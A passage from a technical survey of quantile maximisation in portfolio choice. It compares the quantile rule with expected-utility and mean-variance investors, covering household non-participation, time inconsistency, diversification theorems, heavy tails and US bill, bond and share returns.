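A 2010 study by Jessica Wachter and Motohiro Yogo, cited by He and colleagues, used a representative survey of about 3,000 US households and found that richer households hold a larger share of their wealth in risky assets. This doesn't fit the simplest version of either rule, because constant relative risk aversion and the one-period quantile rule both imply a share that doesn't vary with wealth. It also counts against Arrow's hypothesis that relative risk aversion rises with wealth, which would make the share fall.

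### Households without shares

Many households own no shares. This is a puzzle for smooth expected utility, which implies that everyone should own some as long as shares have a higher mean return than safe assets. The quantile rule can explain it without assuming any costs or mistaken beliefs. In the example, anyone with a τ below 0.39 holds no shares.

But the same rule implies that everyone who owns shares should own nothing else, whereas most shareholders also have money in the bank. They may keep some of it for emergencies, which a one-period model leaves out, but that doesn't explain why some savers deliberately hold half of a pension in bonds. The rule also doesn't explain why poorer households are less likely to own shares, unless they tend to have a lower τ.

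A small fixed cost can explain why some households hold no shares. For the mean-variance investor with γ = 3, access to the risky asset raises the score from 2.00 to 3.29, which is worth about 1.3 per cent of wealth a year. That is $13 for a household with $1,000 and about $1,300 for one with $100,000. If owning shares costs $50 a year in fees and attention, households with less than about $3,900 stay out. For rich households without shares, this explanation fails, and a low τ or a kink in u is more plausible.

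The length of the period matters too. Suppose yearly returns are independent and lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation as before, and the investor buys once and holds.

| Length of the period | Chance that the risky asset does no better than the safe one |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.49 |
| 1 month | 0.48 |
| 1 year | 0.42 |
| 10 years | 0.26 |
| 30 years | 0.13 |

An investor with τ = 0.30 holds no shares when investing for one year and only shares when investing for ten. The quantile rule can explain why a young household saving for retirement owns no shares only if τ is below 0.13. Corner choices may therefore explain why some households own no shares, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation.

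### What changes if the investor can trade along the way

As the period in the table gets shorter, the threshold approaches one half. This is also why the median has a special role in He and colleagues' model, where the investor can trade at any moment.

They illustrate their result with an investor who continually rebalances to keep a fixed fraction v of wealth in the risky asset. If b is the asset's excess return per year, σ its volatility and T the number of years left, the τ-quantile of the logarithm of wealth growth, measured relative to the safe asset, is

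(bv − ½σ²v²)T + vσ√T × z_τ,

where z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Rebalancing adds a squared term in v, so the quantile is no longer a straight line in the risky share and a mixture can be best. The maximum is at v = b/σ² + z_τ/(σ√T), or at zero if that is negative. With b = 5 per cent and σ = 18 per cent, the best fractions are as follows.

| Time left | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.60 |
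|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62% | 154% | 199% |
| 5 years | 24% | 154% | 217% |
| 1 year | 0% | 154% | 295% |
| 1 month | 0% | 154% | 642% |

An investor with τ = 0.30 may plan today to keep 62 per cent in the risky asset for ten years. Halfway through, the investor applies the same rule and wants 24 per cent, and in the last three and a half years wants none, so the investor's choices are time-inconsistent. Over short intervals, the term with √T is much larger than the term with T, so an investor below the median wants no risk and one above it wants as much as possible. At the median, z_τ is zero, so the best fraction doesn't depend on the time left.

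This is the intuition behind a result by He and colleagues. They treat the investor at each date as a separate player in a game, and a plan passes their test if no player can gain by changing the holdings for a short interval. Among the plans they consider, the only one that passes for quantiles below the median holds no risky assets, and none passes for quantiles above it. The published version, *Dynamic portfolio selection under quantile maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

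At the median, one plan remains for each floor below initial wealth. It puts everything above the floor in the fastest-growing portfolio, known as the Kelly portfolio. In the example, the investor starts with 100 and invests for ten years, with all future wealth discounted at the safe rate. Median final wealth is about 109 with a floor of 80, 124 with a floor of 50, and 147 with no floor. The quantile rule alone no longer determines how much risk to take, because the investor must also choose the floor.

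With a floor of 50, a median maximiser who could commit to a plan on the first day would instead choose one that ends with either 313 or 50, each with probability one half. He and colleagues use the upper median, so they value this plan at 313. Under the lower median, the investor can get as close to 313 as they like by making the good outcome slightly more likely than the bad one. The plan spends nothing on raising wealth in the worse half of outcomes, since the median doesn't depend on it. But once wealth falls below 100, the median of the plan's final wealth drops to 50, and an investor who reconsiders will want to abandon it.

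An investor who keeps reconsidering the plan without foreseeing that they will does worse still. They always follow the plan that looks best at that moment, and they take more and more risk as the end approaches. Their median wealth tends to 50, which is the floor, compared with 124 for the plan that survives reconsideration.

The floor could also explain why richer households hold a larger share in risky assets. If the floor stays at 50 while wealth grows from 100 to 200, the part above the floor rises from half of wealth to three quarters. He and colleagues simulated 3,000 households with floors of 40 to 60 per cent of initial wealth and found that the link between wealth and the risky share grows stronger with age, as it does in Wachter and Yogo's data. They had no data on how much returns vary across households, so they chose values for that variation. They also proved that, in their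 market, an expected-utility maximiser with u(W) = ln(W − floor) chooses the same strategy, so the household pattern doesn't favour median maximisation over expected utility.

Time inconsistency also arises with preferences other than quantile preferences. *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences* (Liang, 2023) describes it as inherent in continuous-time portfolio choice for a broad class of non-linear preferences over distributions, including rank-dependent utility.

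Changing the objective also avoids the all-or-nothing result. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* has the investor maximise, in each period, the quantile of the current payoff plus the value of continuing. In a two-period example, the market switches between calm and volatile states. If the market is volatile in the last period, a cautious investor holds only the safe asset, as in the one-period rule. In the first period, the same investor holds some of the risky asset even if the market is volatile, because the market may be calm by the next period and a modest position raises the targeted quantile. The mixture comes from uncertainty about the future state of the market, which a one-period investor doesn't face.

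## Several risky assets: when a quantile maximiser diversifies

With one safe and one risky asset, the quantile of wealth is a straight line in the risky share, so the best choice is at one end. With two risky assets, the quantile generally follows a curve. It depends on how often the two assets do badly together, and a mixture can have a higher or lower quantile than either asset alone.

### Two first-order conditions

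Let X and Y be the gross returns on two risky assets. An investor with initial wealth of 1 puts a fraction w in the first asset and the rest in the second, so final wealth is W = wX + (1 − w)Y. As before, w must lie between 0 and 1.

An expected-utility maximiser who moves a small amount h from Y to X changes wealth by h(X − Y) in each outcome, and utility by about u′(W) times that. At the best mixture these changes average to zero:

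E[u′(W)(X − Y)] = 0.

If u is concave, every w that satisfies this condition is a maximum, because the second derivative, E[u″(W)(X − Y)²], is never positive.

For the quantile maximiser, write q for Q_τ(W) and suppose that X and Y have a continuous joint density. As w changes, q must move so that the probability of W ≤ q stays at τ. Moving h into X shifts wealth by h(X − Y). This carries a net probability of about h × g × E[X − Y | W = q] upwards across the level q, where g is the density of W at q and the expectation covers only outcomes in which wealth equals q. Raising the level by dq brings back about g × dq. The two amounts must cancel, so

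dq/dw = E[X − Y | W = q],

and the best mixture, if it contains both assets, satisfies

E[X − Y | W = Q_τ(W)] = 0.

Proposition 3.10 of de Castro and colleagues gives the same derivative in the form (E[Z] − q)/(1 − w), where Z has the distribution of X given W = q. The two forms agree because, when W = q, Y = (q − wX)/(1 − w) and so X − Y = (X − q)/(1 − w). At the optimum E[Z] = q, so each asset returns q on average when wealth equals its quantile q.

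The expected-utility condition averages over all outcomes, giving more weight to those with high marginal utility. The quantile condition uses only the outcomes where W = q, so larger losses in outcomes already below q don't affect it. Satisfying the quantile condition is also weaker evidence of an optimum, because the worst mixture can satisfy the same equation.

### Two uniform assets

Suppose X and Y are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When q is small, the outcomes with W ≤ q form a triangle with sides q/w and q/(1 − w). Its area is the probability τ, which gives

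q = √(2τw(1 − w)).

This is highest at w = ½. The first-order condition gives the same answer. Along the edge of the triangle where W = q, X is uniform between 0 and q/w, so its average is q/(2w), which equals q only when w = ½.

| τ | Quantile of one asset | Quantile of the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

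An investor who maximises a quantile below the median splits wealth equally between the two assets. Above the median, the investor holds only one asset and is indifferent between the two. The equal split still satisfies the first-order condition above the median, but it is the worst choice there. De Castro and colleagues also assign the equal split to τ = 0.5, although every mixture has the same median.

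### A test for holding only one asset

The derivative also shows when an investor who holds only X should add some Y. At w = 1, wealth is X, and the derivative becomes Q_τ(X) − E[Y | X = Q_τ(X)]. If the assets are independent, the conditional expectation equals E[Y], so moving a little money into Y raises the quantile whenever E[Y] is greater than Q_τ(X).

An expected-utility maximiser holding only X gains from adding a little Y when E[Y] exceeds E[u′(X)X]/E[u′(X)], the mean of X weighted by marginal utility. A concave u gives low outcomes more weight, so this weighted mean is at most E[X]. A strictly risk-averse investor therefore adds some Y whenever the two independent assets have the same mean. A quantile maximiser may not, because Q_τ(X) can exceed E[X].

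The test gives the right cutoff in each of these examples from de Castro and colleagues. In all of them, the two assets are independent and uniformly distributed, and Y ranges from 0 to 1.

| Range of X | Q_τ(X) is below E[Y] when | Best portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | τ < 0.25 | equal split below the cutoff, X above it |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | τ < 0.25 | a mixture below the cutoff, X above it |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | τ < 0.5 | a mixture below the cutoff, Y above it |
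| 0.5 to 1 | never | X at every τ |

In the first row, X dominates Y, yet an investor with τ = 0.1 puts half the money in Y. The equal split has a higher 0.1-quantile than X alone (about 0.32 versus 0.2) because the two assets seldom do badly together. In the last row, an expected-utility maximiser with a concave u also holds only X, since any weighted mean of X is at least 0.5.

The test considers only small changes, so it can miss a better mixture that needs a larger one. De Castro and colleagues give an example in which X runs from 0.5 to 1.5, with 40 per cent of its probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a little Y never helps, but at τ = 0.4, putting a fifth of the money in Y raises the quantile from 0.60 to about 0.62.

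### Three theorems on the tails

De Castro and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the best portfolio contains both assets for every sufficiently low τ if the assets have the same finite worst return and their joint density is continuous, positive and finite. The proof compares the probabilities that different portfolios end within a small distance t of the worst return. This probability is roughly proportional to t for X alone, but to t² for an equal split, because both assets must then do badly. With the uniform assets and t = 0.01, the probabilities are 1 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

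Theorem 2 covers assets with different worst returns. Let m and M be lower and upper bounds on the joint density over the relevant region. If the worst return on X exceeds the worst return on Y by at least M/(2m), then under the theorem the investor holds only X for every τ up to a chosen level, and a corollary extends this to all τ. Both statements need correcting because M/(2m) is a pure number, while the gap between the worst returns depends on the unit of measurement. In the second row of the table above, the gap is 0.25, which is too small for the theorem to apply. Multiplying all amounts by 100 raises the gap to 25, so the theorem applies and rules out the mixture, even though the mixture is best below τ = 0.25. The condition should compare the gap with M/(2m) times the length of Y's range.

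The extension to all τ also fails. If X is uniform on [0.5, 0.6] and Y is uniform on [0, 1], the assets meet the condition, but the 0.9-quantile is 0.59 for X and 0.9 for Y. The conclusion does hold for all sufficiently low τ, given the corrected gap, bounded returns and density bounds that hold everywhere.

Theorem 3 concerns high quantiles. The two assets have the same worst return a and the same best return b, both finite. Fix a level τ̄ and let m and M bound the joint density wherever at least one asset is above the τ̄-quantile of X. If

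Q_τ̄(X) − a ≥ (b − a) × M/(2m),

then the investor holds a single asset at every τ from τ̄ upwards. For the uniform assets M = m, so the theorem gives the exact cutoff of 0.5. Since Q_τ̄(X) is below b, the condition can hold only if M is less than twice m. That rules out most densities that thin out towards the best return.

### One mixture below the cutoff, one asset above it

In the uniform example, every investor with τ below 0.5 holds the same mixture. De Castro and colleagues show that this pattern extends to other joint densities if, for some weight w, the density has a single peak at X = Y and is symmetric around it along each line of outcomes where the mixture with weight w gives the same wealth. All investors with τ up to a cutoff τ₀ then hold this mixture, and those with higher τ hold a single asset. For symmetric distributions, τ₀ is 0.5.

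When two independent normal assets have the same mean and variances of 1 and 2, investors who maximise a quantile τ below the median put two thirds of their money in the less variable asset, which minimises the portfolio's variance. Those who maximise a quantile above the median put everything in the more variable one. If the variances are both 1 but the means are 1 and 1.5, the conditions fail and the mixture changes with τ. In the simulations, investors hold both assets up to a τ of about 0.30 and only the one with the higher mean above that. The test for holding only one asset gives a cutoff of 0.31.

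The corollary that applies the result to any two independent assets with the same single-peaked density is too broad. Two independent Cauchy assets (Student t with one degree of freedom) can have the same symmetric, single-peaked density, yet every portfolio that mixes the two has the same distribution as either asset alone, so the investor is indifferent at every τ. The result holds for independent, identically distributed normal assets and for a symmetric joint Student t distribution.

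The cutoff depends on skewness. De Castro and colleagues simulate two independent assets, each with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a long upper tail. They find that the investor splits equally between the assets up to a τ of about 0.80. The mean of each asset is 1, which is its 0.68-quantile, so even an investor whose τ is somewhat above 0.5 gains from diversification.

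In another simulation, Y equals X plus independent noise with a mean of zero. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser holds only X, because such noise never raises expected utility. The quantile investor also holds some Y at every τ up to about 0.60. The density of X falls as X rises, so more outcomes lie just below the quantile than just above it, and a little noise therefore lifts more outcomes above the quantile than it pushes below.

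Adding a safe asset brings back the all-or-nothing choice between safe and risky holdings, because the straight-line argument applies to any fixed mixture of the risky assets. Suppose there are two independent copies of the earlier risky asset, each with a mean return of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 18 per cent, and a safe asset that returns 2 per cent. An equal split between the risky assets has a standard deviation of 12.7 per cent. Investors with τ below about 0.35 hold only the safe asset, those with τ between 0.35 and 0.5 split equally between the two risky assets, and those with τ above 0.5 hold just one risky asset.

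### Why concave utility always splits equally

*The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) cites Paul Samuelson's 1967 theorem that an investor with a strictly concave utility function u puts the same amount in each of several independent assets with identical distributions and finite variance.

With two assets, the portfolio with weights w and 1 − w has the same distribution as the one with the weights swapped, so both have the same expected utility. The equal split pays the average of these two portfolios' payoffs in every outcome. Since u is concave, the utility of that average is at least the average of the two utilities. Taking expectations shows that the equal split is at least as good as either portfolio.

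The argument fails for quantiles at the last step. Averaging two portfolios with the same τ-quantile can give a portfolio with a lower one.

### Two bonds and a 5 per cent tolerance

This can happen even when τ is low. Suppose two independent bonds each cost 100 and pay 105, except that each has a 4 per cent chance of paying nothing. An investor with 100 can buy one bond or put 50 in each.

A single bond pays nothing with probability 0.04, which is below 0.05, so its 0.05-quantile is 105. With the equal split, both bonds pay with probability 0.9216, exactly one pays with probability 0.0768, and neither pays with probability 0.0016. The payoff is therefore at most 52.5 with probability 0.0784, so the 0.05-quantile is 52.5. Any other split has a 0.05-quantile equal to 105 times the larger weight, so an investor with τ = 0.05 does best with one bond and worst with the equal split.

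| τ | One bond | Equal split | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.0016 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| above 0.0016, up to 0.04 | 0 | 52.5 | equal split |
| above 0.04, up to 0.0784 | 105 | 52.5 | one bond |
| above 0.0784 | 105 | 105 | indifferent |

The bonds don't contradict Theorem 1, which requires a continuous density and guarantees diversification only below some unspecified level of τ. A 0.05-quantile maximiser still prefers a single bond, with its quantile of 105, when more bonds are available. With a hundred independent bonds in equal amounts, the 0.05-quantile is 97.65, and as the number grows, wealth settles near its mean of 100.8. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility values one bond at about 96.8 and an equal split between two at about 100.0, so they diversify.

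### When a merger adds to measured risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) propose four properties for a good measure of risk. One is subadditivity, which means that the combined risk of two positions is no more than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk doesn't always satisfy it. If two people each put 100 in a different bond, each has a 5 per cent value at risk of −5, meaning a gain of 5. If they merge their holdings, the 0.05-quantile of the combined 200 is 105, and the value at risk is 95. A bank could therefore meet a limit on its value at risk by splitting itself in two. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, has since replaced value at risk in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall, which is subadditive.

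Rostek's reply, described earlier, is that a quantile maximiser doesn't care about spread as such. An investor who owes 105 at the end of the year and accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the payment should buy one bond, which covers the debt with probability 0.96, while the equal split covers it with probability 0.92.

Savers without such a debt may care more that the single bond leaves them with nothing 25 times as often as the equal split. The choice also depends on knowing the default probability precisely. If that probability is 5.1 per cent instead of 4, the 0.05-quantile of the single bond falls from 105 to zero, while the equal split's stays at 52.5.

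### Heavy tails

With the bonds, the usual advice reverses only for a narrow band of τ, but with extremely heavy-tailed returns it reverses for every τ below one half. The tail index α describes how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. The probability of a return larger than x in absolute value falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α). The mean is finite if α is above 1 and infinite or undefined if α is below 1.

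Ibragimov and Walden use stable distributions, for which the effect of combining assets has a simple formula. If the returns on n independent assets have the same symmetric stable distribution with index α, centred on zero, the return on an equal split has the same distribution as n^(1/α − 1) times the return on one asset.

| Tail index α | Spread of two assets, relative to one | Spread of ten assets, relative to one |
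|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

Below the median, a larger spread lowers the quantile. When α is below 1, investors with τ below 0.5 therefore hold one asset, and those with τ above 0.5 diversify. The pattern is reversed for normal returns.

For one-sided losses the reversal can cover every quantile. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, study Pareto losses with infinite mean. Suppose each of two independent losses exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. One loss has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 10, and the average of the two has a chance of about 11.5 per cent. Sharing reduces each person's part of a loss but makes them bear losses more often, and here the second effect is stronger at every level. If the same amounts are gains, the average is better at every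 level, and every quantile maximiser diversifies.

Chen and colleagues also prove that this can't happen with assets that have identical distributions and a finite mean. The mean is the average of all the quantiles, and a mixture of such assets has the same mean as a single one. So unless the mixture has the same distribution as a single asset, its quantile must be higher than the asset's at some τ and lower at others. This is why some quantile maximisers diversify and others don't in so many of the examples above.

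According to Ibragimov and Walden, the reversal survives when gains and losses are capped, so it does not require infinite means and can apply to investors who can lose only a limited amount. For any fixed disaster level, a single asset is still safer than a diversified portfolio if the cap is high enough. At a lower probability level the ranking switches back, as it does for the bonds when τ falls below 0.04. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) similarly shows that, at a fixed quantile level, one capped Pareto loss is better than a mixture if the caps are high enough.

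The required cap can be very large. With α = 0.85, two assets and a 1 per cent loss probability, Ibragimov and Walden calculate that a worst loss of 2,672 times the value at risk is enough. They warn that their bound is rough and that the true threshold may be much lower. Under their bound, someone who can lose only their stake would meet the condition only if their value at risk were below 0.04 per cent of that stake.

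Most of the estimates of α they collect for shares and share indices are well above 1, often between 2 and 5, although one study reports a range from 0.9 to 2. Values of α below 1 appear for some operational losses and for the returns from technological innovations. Heavy tails are therefore a good reason for a catastrophe insurer to question diversification, but a weak one for an investor in ordinary shares.

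### Bills, bonds and shares in the United States

De Castro and colleagues apply the quantile rule to monthly US returns from January 1980 to December 2016. The assets are one-month Treasury bills, an index of US government bonds and the S&P 500 share index.

| Asset | Mean monthly return (%) | Standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 0.363 | 0.296 |
| Government bonds | 0.608 | 1.584 |
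| S&P 500 | 0.680 | 3.635 |

A grid search finds the best weights for each τ. It calculates the sample τ-quantile of the portfolio return for many combinations of weights and chooses the combination with the highest quantile. This requires no assumption about the shape of the return distribution.

When investors can hold only bills and either bonds or shares, the results follow the all-or-nothing rule. Investors with a low τ hold only bills, and those with a high τ hold only the other asset. When all three assets are available, investors with a very low τ still hold only bills. Those with a somewhat higher τ hold mostly bills and divide the rest about equally between bonds and shares. The weight on shares grows as τ rises further, and investors with τ above roughly 0.5 hold only shares.

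The mixtures containing bills look inconsistent with the theory, which allows no partial holding of a safe asset. A likely explanation is that the calculation treats the month-to-month variation in bill returns as risk, although an investor knows the bill rate at the start of each month.

For comparison, de Castro and colleagues calculate portfolios for expected-utility maximisers. Mean-variance investors, who maximise the mean minus α/2 times the variance (here α is risk aversion, not a tail index), hold all three assets for most values of α between 0 and 0.5. They hold mainly shares when α is near zero and mainly bills when it is above 0.3. Portfolios for power utility, with relative risk aversion between 10 and 100, look very similar.

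Quantile investors with τ between 0.40 and 0.60 choose roughly the same portfolios as mean-variance investors with α between 0.05 and 0.45. Because returns are in per cent, these values of α correspond to about 5 to 45 on the scale of γ used earlier. Almost the whole range from moderate to extreme risk aversion fits into 20 percentage points of τ. The range is narrow partly because the returns are monthly, and over a short period any risky asset has close to an even chance of beating a safe one. If returns were normally distributed and the bill rate stayed at its average, an investor choosing between bills and bonds would switch to bonds at a τ of about 0.44, and one choosing between bills and shares would switch to shares at about 0.47.

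The sample is too small to estimate such cutoffs precisely. The cutoff between bills and shares is the probability that shares do no better than bills in a month. With 444 months of data, the estimate of this probability has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, almost as large as the difference between the two cutoffs.

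## When both rules choose the same portfolio

In the US data, quantile investors with τ between 0.40 and 0.60 held roughly the same portfolios as mean-variance investors. Such agreement can mean that two investors rank all the available portfolios in the same order, that they order them differently but rank the same one first, or that they choose different portfolios that both lie on the efficient frontier.

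A quantile maximiser violates the independence axiom, so no expected-utility maximiser ranks all gambles the same way. But investors choose from a limited set of portfolios, and for some sets the two maximisers rank every portfolio the same way or at least choose the same one.

### A portfolio that everyone prefers

If portfolio A has at least as high a τ-quantile as portfolio B at every level τ, then every expected-utility maximiser whose utility function u never decreases likes A at least as much as B. This is because expected utility is the average of u(Q_τ(W)) over all τ, where Q_τ(W) is the τ-quantile of wealth W, and u(Q_τ(A)) is never smaller than u(Q_τ(B)). If the two distributions differ and u is strictly increasing, the investor strictly prefers A.

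The converse also holds. Suppose everyone with such a u likes A at least as much as B. One possible u equals 0 up to some wealth level t and 1 above it, and its average is the probability of ending above t. So for every t, A is at least as likely as B to end above t, which is first-order stochastic dominance. By Levy and Kroll's theorem, every quantile of A is at least as high as the same quantile of B.

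In *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, Arzac (1974) credits Massé and Morlat with the link between dominance and expected utility, and names three pairs of authors who later rediscovered it.

Dominance settles few real choices. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither dominates the other. A dominated asset can also belong in the best portfolio, as an earlier example with two uniform assets showed.

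### The median and the mean

A return vector is symmetric about its mean if reversing every asset's deviation from its mean, all at the same time, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A portfolio's deviation is a weighted sum of the assets' deviations, so it is then as likely to be a given distance above zero as below. The median of every portfolio equals its mean, provided the distribution has no gap there. (An even bet on 80 or 120 is symmetric about 100 but has a lower median of 80.)

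On such a menu, a median maximiser ranks every portfolio as an investor with u(x) = x does. Both are risk neutral, so they put everything into the asset with the highest mean and would borrow without limit to buy more. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* notes that median and mean choices can coincide when returns are symmetric but generally differ otherwise.

Symmetry of each asset by itself isn't enough. Here are the returns, in per cent, on two assets in three equally likely states:

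| State | Asset A | Asset B | Two thirds A, one third B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | 5 | −15 |
| 2 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 35 | −25 | 15 |

Each asset returns −25, 5 or 35 per cent with equal probability, so each is symmetric, with a mean and median of 5. The mixture also has a mean of 5, but its median is 15. If a safe asset returned 10 per cent, a risk-neutral investor would choose the safe asset, while a median maximiser would prefer the mixture. The mixture's mean and median differ because of how the two assets depend on each other. If assets are independent and each is symmetric, the whole vector of returns is symmetric.

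### Why elliptical returns lead to the same frontier

Under an elliptical distribution, all portfolios share one shape and differ only in centre and scale. Nguyen writes the payoff of every portfolio as its mean plus its scale times a single random variable, whose distribution doesn't depend on the weights. When variances are finite, it follows that

Q_τ = mean + k_τ × standard deviation,

where k_τ is the same number for all portfolios. If returns are normal, k_τ is the familiar z_τ.

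If two portfolios have the same standard deviation, the one with the higher mean has the same distribution shifted to the right, so it dominates the other. Both kinds of investor therefore want the highest mean available at a given standard deviation. For τ below 0.5, k_τ is negative, so the quantile maximiser also wants the lowest standard deviation at a given mean. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave u wants the same, because under this distribution a higher standard deviation at the same mean is a mean-preserving spread. These two investors therefore choose from the efficient frontier. A quantile maximiser with τ above 0.5 prefers a higher standard deviation at a given mean, as a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser does.

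Heavy tails alone don't invalidate this result. For a joint Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, k_τ is −1.51 at τ = 0.05 and −2.65 at τ = 0.01, compared with −1.64 and −2.33 for the normal. An investor who believed returns followed this distribution instead of the normal, with the same means and standard deviations, would take slightly more risk if τ = 0.05 and slightly less if τ = 0.01, but would still choose from the same frontier.

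The shared shape is a strong requirement. *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean-variance utility functions* (Chamberlain, 1983) shows that when a safe asset is available, mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio only if returns are elliptical. Joel Owen and Ramon Rabinovitch developed portfolio theory for elliptical distributions in the same year. Two assets with independent Student t returns fall outside this class, because the normal is the only elliptical distribution under which asset returns can be independent.

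When two independent normal assets have the same mean and variance, the efficient frontier contains only the equal split. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser and every quantile maximiser with τ below 0.5 therefore chooses it, so the choice cannot be used to tell how cautious an investor is or which rule they follow.

### Matching τ with a degree of risk aversion

When means differ, cautious investors choose different points on the frontier, and a particular τ can be matched with a particular utility function. If returns are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an expected-utility maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion ranks portfolios by the mean-variance score μ − ½γσ², where γ is again absolute risk aversion multiplied by initial wealth.

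To accept a small increase in σ, the quantile maximiser requires −z_τ units of extra mean per unit of σ, and the expected-utility maximiser requires γσ units. The first price is constant, while the second rises with the risk the investor already bears. The two investors stop at the same portfolio, with standard deviation σ*, if

γ = −z_τ/σ*.

For example, suppose there is no safe asset, investors can sell short freely, and the frontier is

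σ² = 0.10² + 4(μ − 0.05)², for μ of at least 0.05.

The least risky portfolio has a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Along the frontier, σ rises by 4(μ − 0.05)/σ for each unit of extra mean. The quantile μ + z_τσ is therefore highest where

4(μ − 0.05) = σ/(−z_τ).

At τ = 0.05, z_τ is −1.645. Combining this condition with the equation of the frontier gives a mean of about 6.6 per cent and a standard deviation of about 10.5 per cent, so the matching γ is 1.645/0.105, or about 15.7. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, give a general formula for the best portfolio. For this frontier, the formula gives the following choices.

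| τ | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (%) | τ-quantile of return (%) | Matching γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 10.2 | −17.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 10.5 | −10.7 | 15.7 |
| 0.10 | 7.1 | 10.9 | −6.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.20 | 8.7 | 12.4 | −1.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.30 | 20.8 | 33.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The choice changes slowly at first and then very quickly, and above a τ of about 0.31 no best portfolio exists. Far out on this frontier, each extra percentage point of standard deviation adds about half a point of mean, which is always worthwhile to an investor whose −z_τ is below 0.5. Ding and Lu's condition for a finite optimum gives the same cutoff. An investor with τ = 0.4 would therefore take ever larger long and short positions, even though that quantile is below the median. The expected-utility maximiser has a best portfolio for every positive γ, because the extra mean needed to justify each additional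 point of standard deviation keeps rising. A ban on short sales would also give the τ = 0.4 investor a best portfolio, by limiting the highest mean available.

As τ rises from 0 towards 0.31, the matching γ falls from infinity to zero. One quantile maximiser and one investor with constant absolute risk aversion therefore choose each frontier portfolio with a mean above 5 per cent. An observer who sees only one choice in this market cannot tell which rule the investor follows.

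### The best quantile is also a target

A quantile maximiser's choice is also optimal for a second, very different utility function. Let q* be the highest τ-quantile of any portfolio on the menu. A portfolio whose τ-quantile is q* falls short of q* with probability at most τ, while one with a lower τ-quantile falls short with probability at least τ. So no portfolio with a lower τ-quantile has a better chance of reaching q*.

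An investor who cares only about the chance of reaching a target is an expected-utility maximiser. The utility function is a step, equal to 0 below the target and 1 at or above it, so its expected value is the probability of success. Manski studied this rule alongside quantile maximisation, under the name "utility mass", but defined success as exceeding the target. He traced the rule to Harald Cramér in 1930 and reported Arrow's 1951 observation that it is a special case of expected utility. Manski suspected that economists had paid it little attention because a step looks uninteresting as a cardinal utility function.

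An investor's target expresses their attitude to risk, much as τ does. If the cumulative curves of two portfolios cross once, investors with targets below the crossing point weakly prefer the safer portfolio, and those with targets above it weakly prefer the riskier one. In the earlier example, gamble A pays 80, 110 or 130 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and gamble B pays 70, 100 or 160 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Someone who needs 105 chooses A, which reaches that target with probability 0.8, against 0.4 for B. Someone who needs 120 chooses B, which reaches it with probability 0.4, against 0.3 for A.

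De Castro and colleagues point out that this goal-reaching problem differs from quantile maximisation, in which the menu determines the target. The step utility function that matches the quantile maximiser's choice must therefore shift whenever the menu changes.

### How a change in the market separates matched investors

In the market above, three investors choose the portfolio with a mean of 6.6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10.5 per cent. One maximises the 0.05-quantile, one has γ = 15.7, and one wants the best chance of returning at least −10.7 per cent. Now suppose the market becomes riskier. The least risky portfolio has a standard deviation of 20 per cent instead of 10, and the frontier is otherwise as before:

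σ² = 0.20² + 4(μ − 0.05)².

| Investor | Mean and standard deviation before (%) | Mean and standard deviation after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | 6.6 and 10.5 | 8.2 and 21.0 |
| γ = 15.7 | 6.6 and 10.5 | 6.6 and 20.3 |
| Target of −10.7 per cent | 6.6 and 10.5 | 11.4 and 23.7 |

The expected-utility investor with γ = 15.7 chooses a portfolio with the same mean as before. The quantile maximiser still requires the same compensation per unit of risk, and so doubles the extra mean over the least risky portfolio from 1.6 to 3.2 points. An expected-utility investor would now need γ = 7.8, half the former value, to choose the same portfolio as the quantile maximiser.

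The target investor changes portfolio the most, because the old target has become hard to reach and a higher mean improves the odds of reaching it despite the added risk. The chance of missing it is still about 17.6 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent under the quantile maximiser's portfolio. The quantile maximiser doesn't pursue the old target, because the best available 0.05-quantile has dropped to −26.3 per cent.

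Even in the original market, where both investors chose the same portfolio, they valued it differently. The portfolio's certainty equivalent was a return of −10.7 per cent for the quantile maximiser and −2.0 per cent for the investor with γ = 15.7. If each had to choose between this portfolio and a guaranteed loss of 5 per cent, the quantile maximiser would take the loss and the other investor would keep the portfolio.

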